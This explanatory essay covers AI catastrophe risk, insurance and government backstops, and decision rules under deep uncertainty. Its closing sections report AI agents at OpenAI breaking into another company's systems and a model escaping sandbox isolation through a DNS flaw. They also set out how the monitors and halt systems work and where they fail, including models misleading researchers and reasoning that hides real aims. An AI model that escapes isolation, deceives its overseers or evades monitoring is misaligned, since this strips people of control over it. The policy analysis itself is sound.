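The other reading is that insurers are cautious about any new product. In 2014 the standard American liability forms gained exclusions for data breaches. Insurers then sold cyber cover separately, which now brings in about $15 billion a year worldwide. AI insurance may be developing in the same way. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for underperforming AI since 2018, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering companies against some errors by chatbots. Berkley's exclusion fits this reading better, because it rules out small, isolated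 claims as well as enormous ones.

Ordinary caution explains most of insurers' AI exclusions so far. An insurer that can't tell whether the chance of a claim is 0.1% or 5% will avoid the risk for that reason alone, even if it would cover a known risk of either size at the right price. Insurers would probably exclude AI whether or not the tail risk was large, so the exclusions are only slight evidence that it is.

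The terms on which insurers resume cover will be more informative. If insurers have detailed claims records and still refuse to cover failures that hit many customers at once, lack of data will no longer explain the refusal. This has partly happened in cyber insurance, where Lloyd's has since 2023 required its policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks.

Neither reading has much bearing on human extinction, because insurers care about losses they might have to pay, and after an extinction nobody would be left to file or pay a claim.

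### A government backstop

If private insurers will not cover the largest losses, the government could. Congress did this for terrorism after 2001, and for nuclear power long before. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, requires each reactor's owner to buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the owners contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability to that amount. Because every owner helps pay for a severe accident at any plant, each has a reason to care about the others' safety.

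Cristian Trout proposed a compulsory government scheme for AI in a 2024 paper. Developers would pay fees based on the risk they created, and in return the government would cover losses too large for private insurers. The government would estimate the risks by surveying experts, including the developers.

The usual objection to a backstop is that companies take less care when someone else will pay, but whether they do depends on the fee. In a hypothetical case, a safety measure costs a developer $50 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. The measure is worth buying because it prevents an expected loss of $100 million a year. If the government covers everything above $10 billion for free, the measure saves the developer only 0.1% of $10 billion, or $10 million a year, and a developer interested only in profit won't buy it. If the developer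 pays a fee equal to the government's expected cost, the measure also reduces that fee by $90 million a year. The developer then saves $100 million a year in total, which is more than the measure costs.

Removing the backstop would not always restore the incentive. A developer with only $10 billion in assets goes bankrupt after paying that much, so it also saves just $10 million a year from the safety measure. Free government cover therefore removes little incentive when losses are larger than a company could ever pay. It does more damage when the company is rich enough to pay, or when the lack of insurance would have stopped it from releasing a dangerous product.

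This also limits what lawsuits can achieve. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, writes that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which sets up a conflict over who pays. Private insurers could in principle help by requiring safety measures before they sell a policy. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers would do this well for AI, because cyber insurers have done little to improve their customers' security.

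To set a fee that rewards safety, a government would also need the probability insurers say they cannot estimate. If it used the AI experts' median forecast from the 2022 tournament, it would charge developers more than five times as much as if it used the superforecasters' median.

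## Planning for AI when the probabilities cannot be trusted

Companies and governments have to decide how much to spend on AI safety even though expert estimates of the danger can differ by a factor of more than 100. The usual method is to multiply the cost of each outcome by its probability and choose the policy with the lowest average cost. When estimates vary this much, this can lead to opposite policies depending on whose estimate is used. Several other decision rules need less information, but each has a weakness.

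### Precaution against ruin

In 2014 Taleb published *The Precautionary Principle* with four colleagues, including Norman and Bar-Yam, who later wrote the January 2020 pandemic note with him. The paper reserves precaution for actions whose harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible. It requires anyone who proposes such an action to show that it is safe, and a lack of known dangers is not enough. The paper includes genetically modified crops in this class because the plants can spread, but excludes nuclear power stations because an accident damages only one region.

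Their argument depends on repetition. Suppose each new AI model has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster from which humanity never recovers. After 1,000 models, the chance of at least one such disaster is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63.

A company can earn back an ordinary loss, but after ruin it can make no further attempts, so a good average over many attempts is not reassuring. The calculation does assume that the risk never changes, however. If developers learned enough from each model to halve the risk of the next one, the total risk would stay below 0.2% however many they built. The argument from repetition is strong only if models become dangerous at least as fast as developers learn to control them.

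In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) applies a similar burden of proof to researchers who claim that an AI system is safe. The worse and less reversible a possible failure, the stronger their evidence should be. Aircraft designers, for example, aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie doesn't propose that number for AI, which has no comparable accident statistics.

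A regulator who took the burden of proof literally would never approve a model. Navaie accepts that people can give a general-purpose AI an effectively unlimited range of inputs, so no finite set of tests can establish its failure rate. Navaie asks only that researchers document their claims well enough for outsiders to check them. In a pilot sample of ten papers on AI alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. Ten papers are too few for a precise estimate, but enough to show that such checks are not routine.

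### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a more extreme conclusion about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His "dismal theorem" implies that, under certain assumptions, the expected benefit of protecting the future is infinite. It combines two ingredients:

1. An extra dollar is worth more to poor people than to rich ones. Economists often assume that its value is proportional to C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. With η at 2, a dollar is worth 100 times as much when consumption falls to a tenth of today's level.
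2. Nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes vary, so analysts have to estimate it from limited data. Even if the outcomes follow a bell curve, the curve might be wider than it looks. Averaging over all the widths it might have produces a fat tail, because the widest curves contribute most of the extreme outcomes.

Far out in the tail, the value of a dollar then rises faster than the probability of a collapse falls. The invented figures below are for a collapse whose size, measured on a logarithmic scale, has a power-law tail with an exponent of 3.

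| Consumption falls to | Chance of a fall at least this large | Value of an extra dollar | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| One hundredth | 1 in 8,000 | 10,000 | 1.25 |
| One ten-thousandth | 1 in 64,000 | 100 million | 1,562 |

Each row doubles the fall on the logarithmic scale, so the chance drops by a factor of eight. The products of chance and value keep growing, and their sum has no limit. If analysts knew the width of the bell curve, the chances would eventually shrink much faster than the values grew, and the sum would be finite.

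Weitzman did not think people should give up everything to protect the future. He put a limit on how bad an outcome could be, which makes the amount worth giving up finite but very sensitive to that limit. In the table, stopping at the third row instead of the second makes the largest product 1,250 times bigger.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Anyone who accepts the second condition should pay almost any price to remove even a tiny chance of total collapse, but people do not behave like that. Weitzman also named pandemics, asteroids and runaway computer systems as possible catastrophes, and if protection against each of them is infinitely valuable, a government cannot use the theorem to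 decide which to deal with first.

Nordhaus's objection refutes the infinite answer. But when analysts assessing AI put a finite value on human survival, their result still depends on that value and on a probability in the part of the tail where they have no data.

### What delay costs

Precaution can also do harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing, because doing nothing has dangers too. Banning a new technology to avert a disaster may instead prevent a cure for a disease. Taleb and his colleagues avoid part of this objection by limiting the principle to irreversible, system-wide harm. But a country that stops developing AI might also face irreversible harm, for instance if a hostile state builds it first.

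In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives that as one reason why stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". The others are AI's benefits and Amodei's belief that developers can build it safely. Amodei runs Anthropic, which would lose a great deal of money from a pause, but the essay also says the industry has to slow down. It proposes laws to require risk assessments and outside testing, and to limit how fast AI may improve itself.

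A rough calculation shows what the dispute about delay depends on. Suppose a one-year delay would cost a million lives because new medicines arrive later. In a world of 8 billion people, the delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.0125 percentage points.

If the risk is 3%, as the AI experts in the 2022 tournament estimated, the extra year needs to remove only 1/240 of it to justify the delay, compared with about 1/30 if the risk is the superforecasters' 0.38%. Either reduction could be achievable if developers spent the year on safety research. Counting future generations would make the case for delay much stronger. But if other developers did not slow down, one company's pause might remove almost none of the risk.

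### Choosing what does tolerably well

Another approach is to stop looking for the best policy and choose one that does tolerably well whatever happens. Researchers at RAND developed a method for this, robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). In outline:

1. Analysts list several policies.
2. A computer works out how each policy would do in a large number of possible futures.
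3. For each future, the analysts calculate every policy's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best policy for that future.
4. They look for the futures in which the most promising policy does badly, and revise the policy to cope with them.

The method resembles a bank stress test with thousands of scenarios in place of a few.

In a simple example, a safeguard costs 5 and halves the chance of a loss of 1,000. Experts agree only that the chance without the safeguard, p, is between 0.1% and 10%. The average cost is 1,000p without the safeguard and 5 + 500p with it, so the safeguard lowers the average cost only if p is above 1%. The experts' range includes values on both sides of 1%, so the usual method gives no clear answer. The table shows the average costs at both ends of the range, and what happens if the same safeguard costs 40.

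| Choice | Average cost if the chance is 0.1% | Average cost if the chance is 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the safeguard for 5 | 5.5 | 55 | 4.5 |
| Don't buy it for 5 | 1 | 100 | 45 |
| Buy the safeguard for 40 | 40.5 | 90 | 39.5 |
| Don't buy it for 40 | 1 | 100 | 10 |

At a price of 5, buying the safeguard wastes at most 4.5 on average, while not buying it could cost an extra 45. Someone who wants to minimize their largest possible regret should therefore buy it. At a price of 40, the safeguard pays for itself only if p is above 8%, and the same person should not buy it.

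A stricter precautionary rule uses only the worst column. Under that rule, the safeguard is still worth buying at 40, because 90 is less than 100, and at any price up to 50. The regret rule justifies buying it only up to 25.25, which is also the most a person should pay if they assume that p is 5.05%, the middle of the range. So in this example the regret rule amounts to choosing a probability, although it appears to avoid doing so.

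The middle of the range may also be too pessimistic. Someone who thinks p is as likely to lie between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10% has an average estimate of about 2.1%, and should pay no more than about 10.7. All these people would buy the safeguard at 5, but they would disagree about buying it at 40. Similarly, in AI policy, accident reporting is easier to justify than a halt to development.

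A weakness of robust planning is that the result depends on which futures the planners include. If one more expert joined the group and said 20%, the regret rule would allow a price of up to 50.25, and the safeguard would become worth buying at 40. A single extreme estimate can therefore change the decision, and many estimates of an AI catastrophe are extreme. A future that nobody has listed has no effect on the choice.

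### Limiting the damage whatever its cause

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and doubt that governments can predict its most serious risks. They therefore propose that governments build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm. Examples include fixing weaknesses in software that criminals would attack with or without AI, protecting whistleblowers, and requiring companies to report accidents. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because everyone would then depend on the same few systems.

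Resilience has an advantage over a safeguard designed for one danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing 1,000, split evenly between a danger people know about and one nobody has imagined. A safeguard that halves the chance of the known danger saves 25 on average. A measure that halves the loss from any cause, such as good backups or spare hospital capacity, saves 50. It also keeps its value if the planners were wrong about which danger was more likely.

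The weakness is that some harms allow no recovery. Human extinction would leave no one to restore a backup. Less extreme disasters can also do permanent harm, because a government backstop that compensates survivors cannot make up for mass deaths. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2023) imagines attackers who exploit a flaw in AI systems that control air traffic infrastructure, kill at least as many people as died on 11 September, and set off an international conflict.

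Supporters of resilience can reply that most catastrophes grow in stages. A pandemic begins with a few cases, so a country that can quickly develop tests and vaccines may stop it before it becomes a global disaster. This is a good reason to invest in resilience against engineered diseases and cyberattacks. The argument is weaker if an advanced AI system is working against the recovery, since it could attack the backups and the people trying to restore them. Resilience is therefore useful alongside prevention, but relying on it instead would be dangerous.

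### Kolt's advice to regulators

Kolt, a legal scholar, proposed that governments prepare for AI disasters by trying to anticipate large-scale harm, using several unrelated kinds of regulation, choosing rules that still work as AI spreads, continuing to test new rules, and giving extra weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs with benefits.

Anticipation is hard because of a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, a government can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. Kolt proposes collecting information earlier, through government tests of the most advanced models, compulsory disclosure by developers, and rewards for employees who report dangers. Kolt also supports acting before the evidence is complete because early measures keep other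 choices open. Sunstein criticises precaution but also thinks regulators should pay something to stay flexible when a loss may be irreversible.

In the second principle, Kolt's most important word is "unrelated", because ten rules that fail for the same reason are little better than one. A government might require chip makers and cloud companies to vet their customers, use taxes or subsidies to get developers to spend more on safety, and limit what users can do with the most powerful models. Kolt would also vary the regulators. Danielsson, an economist who studied how banks create risk by reacting to one another, warns that a single regulator in charge of everything tends to prefer uniformity.

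One of Kolt's suggestions is that private firms compete for AI companies' business as safety auditors, under goals set by the government. This looks risky after the subprime crisis. Rating agencies also competed for the business of the banks whose securities they graded, and their models were far too optimistic. An auditor that depends on its clients for income has reason to be lenient, unless the government chooses the auditor or punishes it for missing dangers.

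Kolt's other principles also have limits. Having people check every important decision by an AI system would be extremely expensive at large scale, so Kolt wants governments to invest in automated checks. Those checks may use AI that makes the same mistakes. Governments can test some rules by experiment, for example by checking whether cash rewards uncover more flaws than an ordinary reporting scheme, but they cannot test how many global catastrophes a rule prevents this way.

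### What the laboratories changed in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. Three years earlier, Kolt had complained that safety rules focused on released products and neglected research and development, the stage at which this failure occurred.

OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and restored the work in stages. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Another reason for the pause was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's highest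 category of hacking ability.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches.

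On 20 September a model in training found another way out by using a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses, which let it send questions to an outside chatbot, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job kept running for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and blocked the route in two ways.

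OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the resulting system, which combines four kinds of protection: training models to behave as intended, isolating them, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. Models now train without internet access, and the company's strongest models keep trying to break through the barriers. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. A model must pass one safety review before staff can use it in ordinary work and another before public release.

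A central halt system covers all the research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself breaks down. OpenAI wants to add safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear reactor.

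Anthropic voluntarily committed to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees'. By November, according to Amodei, it had begun working with them and taken first steps towards following the other rules the essay proposes for the industry.

### Failures that nobody has listed

Cutting a model off from the internet is mainly a defence against a repeat of OpenAI's two incidents. It also blocks any unknown failure that needs an outside connection, so it is more useful than closing a single gap. But the September escape happened after OpenAI had strengthened its barriers in response to the July one, so people had again missed a route. The protection also ends early, when OpenAI's staff start using a model for ordinary work, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. A failure that isolation kept hidden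 may first appear there, where it can do more damage.

Monitoring covers more, but the automated investigators look for specific problems, such as unauthorised access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards. A model that quietly gave researchers misleading results might not trigger an alert. The investigators also examine the model's written reasoning, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real aims. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. If a monitor shares a weakness with the model it checks, both could fail at the same time.

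The halt system doesn't depend on the kind of failure, so it is the most useful of these measures against a danger that nobody has listed. But somebody still has to notice the danger, and the model must still be running on computers that the system controls. Suppose people notice an unfamiliar failure 30% of the time, decide to stop it soon enough in 80% of those cases, and have a halt system that works 99% of the time. They stop the failure in

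0.30 × 0.80 × 0.99 ≈ 24% of cases.

A perfect halt system would barely change that figure, while noticing twice as many failures would double it. The 35 seconds also exclude the time before someone decides to act, and in September most of the delay came after a person had started checking.

A pause helps against unlisted failures if people use the time to look for them. Both of OpenAI's long pauses followed an incident, so their main purpose was to fix what had gone wrong. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting period that would apply even without an incident. A developer would register each new version of a powerful model with an auditor, and for a fixed number of days could use it only for safety tests. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90.

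If testers would find a certain failure once in every 100 days on average, they have about a 10% chance of finding it in 10 days and a 59% chance in 90. A longer wait improves the odds even if nobody can name the failure in advance, provided the tests are able to reveal it. But if a rival in a country without the rule releases its model 90 days earlier, some of the danger may move there.

Safety cases could help when people are unsure, because a developer must stop unless there is a convincing argument for going ahead, whereas with an ordinary list of tests the developer goes ahead unless a test reveals a problem. This puts Taleb's burden of proof in a form that a company could apply. The argument can still contain a mistake or leave out a danger, and Ord and colleagues showed for particle accelerators that this possibility can matter far more than the small risk calculated in the argument.

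Outsiders may notice dangers that a company's own staff have missed. Amodei wants the law to require evaluators like those at Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears to be much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tight restrictions would most reduce evaluators' ability to find failures that nobody had listed in advance, because they could not investigate anything odd outside the agreed tests.
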